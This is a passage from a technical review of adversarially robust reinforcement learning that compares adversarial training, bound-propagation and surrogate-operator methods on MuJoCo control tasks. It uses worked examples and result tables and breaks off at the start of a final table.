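When both networks learn, neither has a fixed target. Suppose the agent controls a number x, the adversary controls y, and the agent's return is xy. The balance point is x = y = 0, where neither can gain by moving. But if they start at x = 1 and y = 0 and take turns following their own gradients, the adversary makes y negative, the agent then makes x negative, the adversary makes y positive, and so on. With small steps, they circle the balance point indefinitely. *UACER* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that this kind of instability occurs even in linear control problems with quadratic costs.

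MixedNE-LD is meant to stabilize training with Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to each gradient step on the policy weights. Training then samples from a range of good policies and is less likely to get stuck on one. QARL makes the adversary nearly random at first and gradually lets it choose more harmful actions. CAT (curriculum adversarial training) increases the adversary's strength on a schedule set by hand.

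UACER (uncertainty-adaptive critic ensemble) changes the critics instead. Both players have several critics, and learn from the value

average of the critics + β × their standard deviation

where β starts at 1 and decays towards 0. If three critics value an action at 8, 10 and 12, the estimate is 12 early in training and close to 10 at the end. The early bonus encourages each player to try actions on which its critics disagree, and the average smooths out the errors of any single critic.

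Wu and colleagues prove that this estimate converges to the true value, but they assume that the average of the critics is exact. If each of K unbiased critics has an independent error of typical size σ, the average still has an error of about σ/√K.

They tested UACER, built on top of QARL, on four tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of MuJoCo simulations. As in RARL, the adversary pushes on the body. After 200 rounds of alternating training, they froze each agent and trained a new adversary against it. The returns below are averages over five runs, with standard errors:

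| Training | Cartpole, sparse reward | Walker-Run | Hopper-Hop | Cheetah-Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RARL | 107 ± 183 | 258 ± 50 | 14 ± 16 | 268 ± 52 |
| MixedNE-LD | 0 ± 0 | 233 ± 41 | 15 ± 14 | 227 ± 54 |
| CAT | 0 ± 0 | 229 ± 24 | 10 ± 10 | 193 ± 14 |
| QARL | 111 ± 189 | 254 ± 47 | 9 ± 8 | 293 ± 42 |
| UACER | 335 ± 7 | 342 ± 8 | 97 ± 17 | 313 ± 30 |

UACER has the highest average on every task, but its lead over the next-best method exceeds two standard errors only on Hopper-Hop. Its scores also vary much less between runs on Cartpole and Walker-Run. Langevin noise, CAT's schedule and QARL's gradual adversary brought no clear gain over RARL. These are a competitor's reruns, though, and the original developers might have tuned their methods better.

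Wu and colleagues also tested performance under changed masses and friction during training, and measured the average drop from one evaluation to the next. On Cartpole the drop was 17% for UACER and 36% for QARL, and on Walker-Run it was 1.7% for UACER and 4.5% for QARL. On Cheetah-Run, UACER's drop was 7.7%, larger than the 4.5% for SAC, the underlying algorithm, trained without an adversary.

### An adversary that is too strong

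Pinto and colleagues warned in 2017 that very large forces make learning unstable, and that a strong enough adversary can always stop the agent from doing its task, which leaves the agent without useful feedback. Tessler and colleagues had this problem on InvertedPendulum, a task of balancing a pole on a cart, where their PR-MDP agent did worse than plain DDPG. In theory, which player gets more updates should not matter for PR-MDP, but performance fell when they gave the adversary more updates than the agent. This may be partly because the agent had fewer updates.

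The usual remedy is to set a different force limit for each task, as Wu and colleagues did. Other methods vary the adversary's strength during training. CAT follows a fixed schedule, while A2P adjusts the size of action perturbations to the agent's current performance.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, build the limit into the adversary's objective. Their method, CoDRA (cost-to-disturbance ratio adversarial training), uses costs instead of rewards, and the adversary tries to maximise

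total cost to the agent / total squared force

A 10% larger force raises the squared force by 21%, so the adversary gains only if the agent's cost rises by more than 21%. For a fixed adversary, the agent still minimises its cost. The method needs a second critic to estimate future squared force, but it has no penalty weight to tune.

Taken literally, this ratio can favor an adversary that barely pushes. Suppose the agent's cost is 1 with no force and rises by 3 for each unit of squared force. The ratio is then 4 at one unit and 103 at a hundredth of a unit. The implementation adds 1 to each of the two quantities that scale the gradients, which in effect adds 1 to the ratio's numerator and denominator. In the example, the ratio becomes 2 with no force and 2.5 at one unit, so the adversary gains by pushing. Lee and Lee add the 1 to keep the denominators away from zero, but it also seems to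 keep the adversary active.

They compared DDPG-based versions of each method on two balancing tasks, with 20 runs each. The tests used a constant sideways force instead of the learned adversary, so the results do not measure worst-case robustness. On InvertedPendulum with no force, the average cost was 0.61 for DDPG, 1.91 for CoDRA, 4.24 for PR-MDP and 8.17 for NR-MDP, so training against an adversary can make ordinary performance much worse. But RARL, which restricts its adversary only by the force limit, had an average cost of 0.59 and was also the best method under the largest force.

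CoDRA did far better on InvertedDoublePendulum, which has two linked poles and ends the episode when they fall. With no force, its cost was 0.08, about a thirtieth of DDPG's. At a force of 4, the poles fell in 8% of its episodes, compared with 54% to 100% for the main alternatives. At a force of 6, beyond the training limit of 5, they fell in 78% of its episodes, and its cost was only slightly lower than RARL's. It also did poorly when the lower pole was light and the upper one heavy, with a cost of 6.17 compared with 1.65 for PR-MDP.

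Lee and Lee added a baseline missing from the RARL experiments, a DDPG agent trained under random pushes. On the double pendulum, this agent had a lower cost than RARL at every force up to 2. At a force of 2, the DDPG agent's cost was 2.54, compared with 0.62 for CoDRA. So a learned adversary helped, but only when its strength was restrained. Both tasks have one motor and one disturbing force, so a short grid of force values would have covered the adversary's options at each step. CoDRA has not yet been tested on a robot with many joints.

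## Bounding the actions and values an adversary can reach

When gradient search or a learned adversary misses the worst action, the agent looks safer than it is. Bounding methods err toward making it look less safe, because they calculate limits that no allowed observation or action can exceed rather than search for a bad action.

### From intervals to straight lines

Interval bound propagation, which WocaR-DQN uses to find the reachable joystick commands, replaces each number in a network with a range. Suppose a policy reads two observations, x and y, whose true values are both 0, and an adversary can shift each by up to 0.1. The first layer has two ReLU units, which compute x + y and x − y and turn negative results into zero. The second layer adds their outputs to give one torque.

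Both x + y and x − y lie between −0.2 and 0.2. After the ReLU, each unit lies between 0 and 0.2, so the torque lies between 0 and 0.4.

The true upper limit is only 0.2. The first unit reaches 0.2 only when x = y = 0.1, and then the second unit is 0. Intervals bound each unit separately, so they don't rule out both units peaking together.

A linear relaxation keeps some of that information by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines, as CARRL does. For an input z between −0.2 and 0.2, the ReLU's output never rises above the line 0.5z + 0.1. Adding the lines for the two units gives

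0.5(x + y) + 0.1 + 0.5(x − y) + 0.1 = x + 0.2

The y terms cancel, so the torque cannot exceed 0.3. The CROWN method carries such lines through the whole network. CROWN-IBP saves time by using intervals for the hidden layers and lines for the final calculation, as this example does. Semidefinite relaxations give tighter bounds but require more computation.

### Bounding the policy or the critic

A robust method can apply these calculations to either of the agent's networks. Applied to the policy network, they give a lower and an upper limit for each torque. These ranges form a box that contains every action a false observation can cause, and usually other actions that no false observation can cause. The method still has to find the most harmful action in the box.

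Bounding the critic gives a value that its output cannot fall below for any action in the box. This needs no search, but the bound may be far below the true minimum. For the one-joint critic Q(a) = a⁴ − a² + 0.2a, with torques from −1 to 1, the first term is at least 0, the second at least −1 and the third at least −0.2. Adding these gives a lower bound of −1.2, while the true minimum is −0.396. The bound is loose because no torque minimizes all three terms at once, since the first requires a = 0 and the third requires a = −1.

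### WocaR-PPO

Liang and colleagues bound the policy in WocaR-PPO, the version of WocaR-RL for continuous actions. It adds a worst-attack critic, written Qw here, to PPO's policy network and value network V. The agent collects experience without an attacker, so the method needs no extra simulation. Each round of training then has four steps:

1. Bounds on the policy's mean output give the box of torques that an adversary could cause in each next state s′.
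2. Fifty steps of gradient descent on Qw look for the action â in the box with the lowest value.
3. The worst-attack critic learns from the target r + γ Qw(s′, â).
4. The policy learns from PPO's usual loss plus two robustness losses.

Steps 1 to 3 apply the worst-attack Bellman operator with the box in place of the exact reachable set.

The method has three losses of its own. The estimation loss, used in step 3, is the average squared difference between Qw(s, a) and its target.

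The worst-attack policy loss favours actions that keep a high value under attack. In PPO, it adds κ Qw(s, a) to the advantage, which estimates how much better an action was than the policy's average. With κ = 0.8, an action with an advantage of 3 and a worst-attack value Qw of 1 scores 3.8, while one with an advantage of 2 and a Qw of 4 scores 5.2, so training favours the second. Liang and colleagues raised κ gradually from 0 to 0.5 on Ant and to 0.8 on the other robots.

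The regularisation loss multiplies SA-PPO's penalty on changes in the policy's output by a state importance weight w(s), as in WocaR-DQN. PPO has no ordinary Q-network, so here the weight is V(s) − min Qw(s, a), the state's ordinary value minus the value of its worst action. A policy whose output changes less also has a smaller box of actions the adversary can reach, which brings its worst-attack value closer to its ordinary value.

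### What gradient descent does to the guarantee

If step 2 found the exact minimum, the critic for a fixed policy would converge to a lower bound on that policy's value under the worst attack, because the extra actions in the box can only lower the minimum, as they do in WocaR-DQN.

Gradient descent removes this guarantee because it may stop above the box's minimum. On the one-joint critic, suppose the reachable torques run from 0.1 to 0.3 and the box from 0 to 0.5. Descent from 0.2 ends at 0.5 and returns −0.0875, which is still a valid lower bound on the true worst case of −0.022. If the reachable torques instead run from −0.8 to 0.3 and the box from −0.9 to 0.5, the same search again returns −0.0875, but the true worst case is −0.396. The loose box lowers the estimate and the failed search raises it, so the estimate can fall on either side of the true worst case.

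Liang and colleagues argue that the box is generally small and that 50 steps are enough. They also present the lower bound as an advantage over ATLA, whose adversary may be too weak. For continuous torques, however, this advantage depends on the search succeeding. On Walker2d and Ant, the critic's estimates followed the same trend as the agent's returns under PA-AD. But the two were on different scales, so the comparison doesn't show whether the estimates were below the returns.

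### Returns, samples and hours

Liang and colleagues tested each agent with the five standard observation attacks. Each cell gives the return without an attack, then the lowest return under the five attacks. RADIAL-PPO is a bounding method described below.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLA | 3,291 / 1,232 | 3,842 / 1,224 | 6,157 / 2,576 | 5,359 / 220 |
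| PA-ATLA | 3,449 / 1,529 | 4,178 / 2,248 | 6,289 / 3,840 | 5,469 / 2,986 |
| RADIAL-PPO | 3,740 / 1,439 | 5,251 / 1,395 | 4,724 / 2,674 | 5,076 / 1,544 |
| WocaR-PPO | 3,616 / 2,390 | 4,156 / 2,722 | 6,032 / 4,269 | 5,596 / 3,164 |

WocaR-PPO has the highest worst-case return on all four robots. Its lead over PA-ATLA is 56% on Hopper but only 6% on Ant. Each method's figures come from an agent with middling performance among 30, so the small lead on Ant may not be reliable. On Walker2d, the WocaR-PPO agent lowered its body, while the PA-ATLA agent hopped on one leg, which Liang and colleagues suspect is a sign of overfitting to one attacker.

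The table below shows what the training cost, with steps in millions.

| Training | Hopper, steps | Hopper, hours | Ant, steps | Ant, hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 2.0 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 8.9 |
| ATLA | 5.0 | 5.6 | 10.0 | 12.8 |
| PA-ATLA | 5.0 | 5.2 | 10.0 | 12.3 |
| RADIAL-PPO | 4.0 | 3.2 | 10.0 | 10.2 |
| WocaR-PPO | 2.0 | 2.3 | 7.5 | 8.7 |

When every method was limited to the number of steps WocaR-PPO used, PA-ATLA's worst return on Ant fell from 2,986 to 1,765. WocaR-PPO's saving in samples is therefore larger than the first table suggests.

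The training times are harder to interpret. The paper's text gives 4 hours for Ant, while its table gives 8.7. WocaR-PPO also finished sooner than SA-PPO on Hopper with the same number of steps, even though it adds a critic and a search to SA-PPO's penalty. According to Liang and colleagues, the search takes 1.68 seconds per batch of 128 transitions and 18% of training time. At that rate, the search on Hopper would have time to process only about 890 batches, or 114,000 of the 2 million transitions. Either the search covers only a small part of the data or one of these figures is wrong.

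Andam and colleagues timed their own versions of the methods on HalfCheetah, using the same number of steps for each. WocaR took 2.1 times as long as PPO and 14% longer than SA-PPO. It took about as long as ATLA and a little over half as long as PA-ATLA.

### A box for a weaker adversary

In September 2026, Andam and colleagues reported that the original WocaR-PPO code computes its box with a fixed perturbation of 0.01 in every environment. The test attacks used the usual budgets, from 0.05 on Walker2d to 0.15 on HalfCheetah and Ant. The training box therefore covers an adversary 5 to 15 times weaker than the one in the tests.

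For the two-unit policy above, intervals computed with a perturbation of 0.01 give a box of torques from 0 to 0.04. An adversary with a budget of 0.15 can push the torque to 0.3, which is outside the box, so even an exact search of the box would give no guarantee at the test budget. The box could cover the reachable actions if the intervals happened to be 15 times too wide, but nothing ensures this.

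In the published description, the pseudocode instead uses a perturbation that grows during training. According to one appendix, intervals and a backward pass produce the bounds, but according to another, projected gradient descent does. Projected gradient descent would search for extreme outputs and could miss some, leaving the box too small. Andam and colleagues found intervals in the code. They don't explain the choice of 0.01, but one plausible reason is that intervals at the full budget were too wide to be useful.

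The original test scores are still valid, since the attackers used the full budgets. It is less clear why the agents did so well. They had an LSTM for memory and a penalty on output changes, both of which had helped earlier agents. When Liang and colleagues removed the penalty, robustness fell but WocaR-PPO still outperformed the ATLA methods, so the worst-attack critic may help even with a box that is too small. They also found that the state weights w(s) helped, but Andam and colleagues report that the original code leaves these weights out.

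Andam and colleagues' own version raises the perturbation on a schedule until it reaches the full test budget. Its lowest returns were −89 on HalfCheetah, 596 on Hopper and 185 on Walker2d, each the worst of the six methods compared. Without an attack it scored 5,666, 3,317 and 6,403 respectively, so excessive caution does not explain the low returns.

These experiments did not test the original code. The new agents had no memory, faced a far larger number of learned attackers and ran on newer versions of the simulated robots. It's also unclear whether their training kept the penalty on output changes, because Andam and colleagues removed SA-PPO's penalty from the other methods to compare each one in isolation. A fair test would be to train agents with the original code, once with a perturbation of 0.01 and once with the full budget, changing nothing else.

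### RADIAL-PPO

RADIAL-PPO, from Oikarinen and colleagues, bounds the policy but has no critic of actions and no search. The bounds cover the probability density that the policy could assign, under a false observation, to an action it took in training. The loss uses the lowest density the bounds allow if the action turned out well, and the highest if it turned out badly.

A Gaussian policy makes this easy to compute. Suppose the agent applied a torque of 0.6, the policy's mean was 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the bounds allow means from 0.4 to 0.7. If the action was good, the worst mean is 0.4, the farthest from the applied torque, which lowers the density there from 88% of its peak to 61%. If the action was bad, the worst mean is 0.6, which puts the peak density at the applied torque. The calculation can treat each torque separately, so it takes little compute even for Humanoid.

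Putting these densities into PPO's loss gives an upper bound on that loss under any allowed false observation. Andam and colleagues report that the released code used a different formula, which takes the worst loss across the lower, upper and unperturbed densities. But the two formulas always give the same value, because the density the paper chooses is already the worst of the three.

Oikarinen and colleagues used only the MaxDiff attack to test the agents on robots. On Walker2d with a budget of 0.15, RADIAL-PPO scored 3,895, compared with 3,652 for SA-PPO and 670 for PPO. This test overstated RADIAL-PPO's robustness. In Liang and colleagues' tests, the PA-AD attack cut its Walker2d score to 1,395 with a third of that budget. RADIAL-PPO's loss evaluates actions using returns from undisturbed episodes, so it doesn't account for attacks whose effects build up over several steps.

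When Andam and colleagues reran RADIAL-PPO, the strongest attack reduced its return by less than 1% on HalfCheetah, but by about 75% on Hopper and 83% on Walker2d. Oikarinen and colleagues avoid calling this kind of training a "certified defense" because bounds on the training data guarantee nothing about new states.

### ROMAX

ROMAX bounds the critic instead. Sun and colleagues developed it as an alternative to M3DDPG, the multi-agent method whose single gradient step can miss the worst case. ROMAX raises a lower bound on the critic's minimum value, whereas M3DDPG raises an upper bound. If training raises the lower bound to 5, the worst-case value must be at least 5.

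ROMAX draws a box around the other agents' actions and uses linear relaxation to compute a lower bound on the critic's value. Each agent then maximises

(1 − κ) × ordinary value + κ × lower bound

The critic's target contains the same mixture. Sun and colleagues keep the ordinary value because the bound may be very loose early in training, but the mixture is not guaranteed to be a lower bound on the worst case. If the ordinary value is 10, the true worst case is 6 and the bound is 2, then giving the bound a weight of κ = 0.25 produces a target of 8, which is above the true worst case. The bound mixes plain intervals with the tighter CROWN-IBP, and the listed minimum weight for plain intervals is 0.9.

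Summed over both roles, ROMAX scored −0.05 in the predator game, compared with −1.53 for M3DDPG. In the hiding game it scored −0.81, compared with −1.46 for MADDPG, the better of the other two methods. A ROMAX prey also kept the highest return when new predators trained against it, although this test used only three random seeds. Each iteration took only 8% longer than in MADDPG. The networks had only 64 hidden units per layer, and the games did not involve jointed robots.

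### TCRL

Some tasks reward an agent but also limit the damage it may do. *TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applies the box of reachable actions to these constrained tasks. Its critic estimates future safety cost, such as penalties for entering a danger zone, so the worst action in the box is the one with the highest estimated cost. Training must keep this worst-case cost below a threshold.

The adversary in TCRL can change its falsification only gradually from one step to the next, although the permitted change grows as the attack continues. The box covers any observation within the budget, regardless of this limit, so it includes the gradual attacks but is more conservative than they require. Two further constraints limit how strongly successive rewards correlate and how suddenly their distribution changes. They are meant to make rewards harder for an attacker to exploit.

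The paper is inconsistent about the worst case. The Bellman operator takes the maximum cost over the box, but the printed training loss takes the minimum, which would estimate the most favourable outcome. A box that is too large gives an upper bound on cost, but the appendix describes this bound as a lower one.

The tests used simulated balls and cars, not MuJoCo robots. Under a gradual attack, a ball running between two boundaries had an average safety cost of 242 with an undefended agent, 29 with an agent trained against a cost-maximising attacker and 1.6 with TCRL. Removing the worst-case cost constraint raised TCRL's figure to 28. With a car circling a danger zone, the three agents had similar costs, between 2.4 and 2.8. Under the cost-maximising attack, the agent trained against it had lower costs than TCRL on all four tasks. The gradual attack uses the same kind of cost network as the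 defence, so it may miss the same weaknesses that the defence misses.

### Loose bounds and cautious agents

Bounds become looser as networks get deeper. Suppose every layer computes the sum and the difference of its two inputs, with offsets large enough to keep all the ReLU units on. The interval bounds double in width at each layer, but the true ranges double only at every second layer. The bounds are therefore twice as wide as the true ranges after two layers and 32 times as wide after ten. Linear relaxation is exact here because it tracks how the terms cancel. It loses accuracy only at units that could be either on or off.

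A larger attack budget leaves more units in that uncertain state and widens every interval. On the one-joint critic, a budget of 0.1 around a torque of 0.2 gives a term-by-term bound of −0.070, while the true minimum is −0.022, a gap of 0.048. Over the full range of torques, the gap grows to 0.804.

A box also describes the reachable set less accurately as the number of joints grows. Suppose false observations can only raise or lower all of Ant's eight torques together, by up to 0.1. If the critic has a slope of 1 for four torques and −1 for the other four, the effects cancel and the critic's value does not change. The box lets each torque move separately, so the critic's minimum over the box is 0.8 lower. With 16 torques, the difference would be 1.6. Tighter bounds on each torque cannot fix this, because the individual ranges are already exact.

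Andam and colleagues found a similar gap on a simulated robot. They estimated how much a false observation could change the policy's output, using convex relaxation and a ten-step noisy gradient search. The relaxation's estimate was far higher throughout training. The true maximum lies between the two estimates, and part of the gap arose because the search missed larger changes that a different one-step method found.

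Loose bounds can make an agent choose the wrong action. Suppose one action is worth 10 normally and 7 in the worst case, but its lower bound is 3. Another is worth 6 normally and 5 in the worst case, and its lower bound is 4. An agent that maximises the lower bound picks the second action, although the first is better both with and without an attack. The Bellman operator also compounds the error. At γ = 0.99, the gap of 0.804 on the one-joint critic could make its values as much as 80 too low.

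Gradually increasing the budget limits this problem, as does mixing in ordinary values. Training on the bounds can also tighten them. Oikarinen and colleagues point to image classifiers that gained much stronger guarantees this way, even though the same bounds were loose on ordinary networks.

Defending agents against attacks can reduce the reward they earn when there is no attack, and the effect varies by task. Without an attack, Xu and colleagues' agents earned 7% to 17% less reward than undefended agents. On HalfCheetah, WocaR-PPO scored 15% less than PPO and RADIAL-PPO scored 34% less, but on Hopper both scored higher than PPO.

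## Replacing the exact minimum with a surrogate operator

Gradient search, learned adversaries and bounds all approximate the value of the worst-case action. A surrogate operator replaces that value in the training target with a different quantity, such as an average that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. This quantity can be easier to compute and can make training less pessimistic, but the critic's values generally no longer converge to the return under the strongest attack, even if every calculation is exact.

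### A penalty on the adversary

Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2024), in *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary*, start from a reference distribution p over false observations, such as Gaussian sensor noise. The adversary may use any other distribution ν, but it pays a penalty that grows as ν moves away from p. It minimises

average Q under ν + α × KL(ν ‖ p)

where Q is the value of the action that each false observation provokes. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far ν differs from p and equals 0 when they are identical. With a small α, the adversary can concentrate on the worst observation. With a large α, it has to stay close to ordinary noise. The lowest possible total has a simple formula, which replaces the inner minimum:

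soft worst case = −α log( average of exp(−Q/α) under p )

Suppose three false observations are equally likely under p and lead to actions worth 10, 8 and 2. Their average is 6.67 and their minimum is 2. The soft worst case is 5.17 for α = 4 and 3.10 for α = 1. On the one-joint critic, with a uniform reference over torques from −1 to 1, the soft worst case is −0.238 for α = 0.1 and about −0.37 for α = 0.01. The true minimum is −0.396.

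The operator is still a contraction, because the soft worst cases of two critics never differ by more than the critics themselves do.

The soft worst case is never below the true minimum, and the gap between them can be larger when harmful observations are rarer under p. If observations with total probability q lead to values within c of the minimum, the gap is at most c + α log(1/q). If p is uniform, requiring one observed number to stay within a given half of its allowed range adds α log 2, or about 0.69α, to this bound. At α = 4, doing this for ten numbers adds 28, and doing it for all 111 numbers in the older version of Ant adds 308. Nakanishi and colleagues put typical discounted returns at 300 to 500 in their later experiments, which used α = 4 on Ant. An attack that needs precise control of many numbers therefore has very little effect on the soft worst case.

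The 2024 method, SofA (soft worst attack), estimates the formula's value from 64 false observations drawn at random from p. The estimate tends to be too high because a finite sample can miss rare, harmful observations. SofA builds on SAC (soft actor-critic), an algorithm that learns from stored transitions and rewards the policy for some randomness in its actions.

In tests with Gaussian noise, the attacker also drew 64 observations, and it favoured the harmful ones more strongly the lower its own α. Against attackers with α of 4 or more, SofA agents trained at α = 4 did about as well as or better than SA-SAC, which adds SA-PPO's penalty on output changes to SAC. The protection weakened as the attacker came closer to the true worst case. On Hopper, SofA agents did worse than SA-SAC when the attacker's α was between 0 and 1, so that it nearly always picked the worst of its 64 observations.

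### Mixing the worst case with the average

A different penalty leads to an adversary that puts a spike of probability on the worst observation and spreads the rest almost evenly. Nakanishi and colleagues approximate the result by

κ × worst value + (1 − κ) × average value

and call the method EpsA (epsilon worst attack). On the one-joint critic, the average over all torques is −0.133, so κ = 0.5 gives 0.5 × (−0.396) + 0.5 × (−0.133) = −0.265.

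This operator is also a contraction, because neither the minimum nor the average can increase the largest difference between two critics. Its gap from the true minimum is (1 − κ) times the distance between the average and the worst value, or 0.131 in the example. The Bellman operator can compound this error, so at γ = 0.99 the critic's values could end up as much as 13 too high.

The mixture still requires a search, because the worst value is one of its two terms. EpsA searches for that value by gradient descent over false observations. It also raises κ from 0 to 0.8 or 1 during training. When κ reaches 1, the average drops out and the target becomes the ordinary worst case, so the surrogate softens the target only before then.

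### How VALT avoids alternating training

ATLA's adversary learns from episodes played against a frozen agent. SAC changes its policy after almost every step, so these episodes quickly go out of date. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) avoids these extra episodes with VALT (virtual alternative training).

VALT relies on the adversary's reward being the agent's reward with the sign reversed. If a false observation leads the agent to apply a torque that its critic values at 3, showing that observation is worth −3 to the adversary. Nakanishi and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, the two players' value functions converge to the same numbers with opposite signs. The agent's critic can therefore also guide the adversary, and both players can learn from the same stored transitions. AR-DDPG had already trained an adversary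 from a shared critic, but that adversary attacked actions rather than observations.

VALT has two versions:

- VALT-EPS uses the mixture. It takes two steps of projected gradient descent from a random start to find a harmful observation, and raises κ to 1.
- VALT-SOFT trains an adversary network to output false observations, using the KL penalty. It resets this network every 1,000 or 2,000 steps, which may help it escape local minima.

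In both versions, the policy also learns from false observations. It chooses a torque based on the false observation, and the critic scores that torque in the true state.

VALT-SOFT's printed training target omits the KL penalty and uses only the average value under the adversary's distribution. In the example with values 10, 8 and 2 at α = 4, this average is 3.78, compared with 5.17 from the full formula. The target is closer to the true minimum, but the contraction proof does not apply to it. Suppose α = 1 and one critic values two observations at 0 and 3, while another values them at 0.5 and 2.5. The critics differ by at most 0.5, but their averages under the adversary are 0.14 and 0.74, a difference of 0.60. At γ = 0.99, the update would increase the largest difference between the critics.

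### VALT on simulated robots

For each method, Nakanishi and colleagues trained eight agents, chose the one with median performance and tested it over 20 episodes per attack. Each cell below gives the return without an attack, then the lowest return under any attack. SAC-PPO is their baseline, in which a SAC agent alternates with a PPO adversary. SA-PPO and ATLA use an LSTM for memory where the original code included one, and most of the robust agents also use the penalty on output changes.

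| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 3,617 / 1,528 | 4,323 / 281 | 5,613 / 2,839 | 5,543 / 3,196 |
| ATLA | 3,484 / 1,806 | 3,948 / 2,359 | 5,082 / 3,504 | 5,433 / 2,408 |
| SAC | 3,199 / 2,979 | 5,866 / 337 | 10,985 / −51 | 6,583 / −1,953 |
| SA-SAC | 3,237 / 2,947 | 5,840 / 5,180 | 6,350 / 2,026 | 6,790 / 68 |
| SAC-PPO | 3,359 / 3,198 | 3,493 / 1,343 | 7,487 / 1,823 | 6,351 / −354 |
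| VALT-EPS | 3,297 / 3,212 | 5,901 / 3,442 | 6,027 / 4,647 | 6,332 / 1,487 |
| VALT-SOFT | 3,228 / 2,986 | 5,604 / 4,981 | 5,881 / 3,584 | 6,719 / 2,757 |

VALT is the best of the SAC methods on HalfCheetah and Ant, but it clearly beats every other method only on HalfCheetah. On Ant, SA-PPO has the highest worst-case return. On Walker2d, the penalty alone does slightly better than VALT-SOFT, and on Hopper, ordinary SAC is already robust at this budget.

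VALT used 1 million simulation steps on HalfCheetah, compared with 10 million for ATLA and 6 million for SAC-PPO. On Ant, it used 3 million, compared with 20 million for ATLA and 13 million for SAC-PPO.

One attack was used only on the SAC agents, because it follows the gradient of the agent's own action critic, which PPO agents lack. VALT's critic is adversary-aware, so it guides this attack better than an ordinary critic would. The attack produced VALT-SOFT's lowest score on Ant. Without it, the lowest score would be 3,088, close to SA-PPO's.

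Nakanishi and colleagues tested how much the surrogate operator contributes on Ant by removing the adversary from the critic's target but keeping it in the policy update. The worst return fell from 2,757 to 1,398 for VALT-SOFT and from 1,487 to 1,155 for VALT-EPS, with standard deviations across episodes above 1,000 in all four cases. Without the penalty on output changes, the same removal raised the worst return from 74 to 157 for VALT-SOFT and from 741 to 1,128 for VALT-EPS. So there is only weak evidence that the softened target makes the agent more robust.

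Training the policy on false observations mattered far more. Without it, and without the penalty, VALT-EPS earned a return of 3 on Ant even without an attack. Nakanishi and colleagues suspect that the policy never learns to cope with the attacks in the critic's target, so the critic's values keep falling. They saw a similar collapse on all four robots when they adapted WocaR-RL to SAC.

### Expectiles

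Clavier, Rachelson and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Expectiles in Reinforcement Learning*, replace the average over next states with an expectile, an average that gives bad outcomes more weight. The expectile m at level τ balances the expected shortfall below m against the expected excess above it:

(1 − τ) × average shortfall = τ × average excess

At τ = 0.5 this is the ordinary mean. Suppose the next state is equally likely to be worth 10 or 4. The mean is 7, but at τ = 0.2 the expectile is 5.2, because 0.8 × (5.2 − 4) = 0.2 × (10 − 5.2). It moves towards the minimum of 4 as τ approaches 0. The new operator is

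new Q(s, a) = r + γ × expectile of the next state's value

The critic can learn the expectile without any search. Training multiplies the squared error by 1 − τ when the target is below the critic's estimate and by τ when it is above. (The printed loss subtracts the target and the estimate in the opposite order, which would give good outcomes more weight, but the definition of the expectile shows that Clavier and colleagues intended the weighting given here.) The method, ExpectRL, needs one critic instead of TD3's two.

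Clavier and colleagues prove that the operator is a contraction and that its fixed point is the exact worst case for a different adversary. This adversary can change the probabilities of the possible next states, but it can't raise one probability relative to another by more than a factor of (1 − τ)/τ, which is 4 at τ = 0.2. In the example, the adversary can make the bad state four times as likely as the good one, which makes the average 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2.

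Expectiles are computed over next-state values, so they account for uncertain dynamics directly but for adversarial actions only indirectly. The walking robot from the first example can keep walking, worth 10, or lock its knee, worth 4. If the policy always keeps walking and the simulator is deterministic, the only next-state value is 10, so every expectile is also 10. An adversary that can lock the knee still reduces the value to 4. Under an action or observation attack, the gap between the expectile and the worst-case value can therefore be as large as with ordinary training.

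MuJoCo's physics is deterministic, so when the simulated body stays the same, any pessimism must come from other variation in the targets, such as changes in the networks during training. Even so, in tests without disturbances, ExpectRL with the best τ for each robot scored higher than TD3 on Ant (4,460 against 3,650), Hopper (3,100 against 2,880) and Walker2d (3,220 against 2,950). It scored lower on HalfCheetah (10,420 against 10,910).

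The robustness tests changed physical parameters such as mass, but did not include an adversary that alters actions or observations. With one parameter varying, the worst return on Walker2d was 680 for TD3 and 2,770 for ExpectRL. The worst return was also higher for ExpectRL on Ant, at 2,650 compared with 2,220, but only slightly higher on Hopper, at 440 compared with 400.

Clavier and colleagues also combined expectiles with domain randomisation, which varies the physical parameters during training and so makes the next state's value uncertain. This combination had a higher worst-case return than M2TD3, a method that searches for harmful parameters, in 9 of 15 tests, but on one Ant test it scored 2,720 and M2TD3 scored 4,130.

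### Regret in place of value

Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues (2024), in *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, change the objective rather than how it is computed. They argue that maximising the worst-case value makes agents too conservative, so they minimise regret, the difference between the agent's value without an attack and with one.

Finding the largest regret exactly would mean searching over every adversary. Belaire and colleagues replace it with cumulative contradictory expected regret (CCER):

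CCER(z) = R(z, a) − min R(s, a) + γ × average CCER(z′)

Here z is the observed state, a is the action the policy chooses there, and z′ is the next state. The minimum is over all states s that could have produced the observation. If an action earns 1 in the observed state but only 0.4 in the worst nearby state, the step adds 0.6.

The equation still contains a minimum, but it is taken over the immediate reward in nearby states rather than the critic's value of different actions. Continuous torques add no difficulty because the action is already fixed. Search errors also do not feed back through the critic, unlike in the worst-attack operator. For a fixed policy, the equation is the ordinary value-learning equation with one-step regret as the reward, so it is a contraction. The algorithm must know or estimate the reward that the same action would earn in other states, and for high-dimensional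 observations, finding the minimum still requires search or sampling.

CCER can differ greatly from the true loss under attack. Suppose an action earns the same immediate reward in the observed state and a nearby one, but leads to a fall ten steps later only from the nearby one. The one-step regret is zero, and CCER then follows the path from the observed state, so it never includes the fall. A policy that earns nothing in any state also has zero regret, so the objective needs a separate incentive to move forward. Belaire and colleagues' discrete-action method adds one by training an agent to maximise ordinary value minus a multiple of CCER.

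For continuous actions, RAD-PPO replaces PPO's advantage with one based on CCER, so that training favours actions with lower regret than the policy's average. Belaire and colleagues built it into the WocaR-PPO code. The table gives returns without an attack, under MaxDiff with ε = 0.15, and under projected gradient descent with ε = 5/255, or about 0.02.

| Task | Training | No attack | MaxDiff | PGD |
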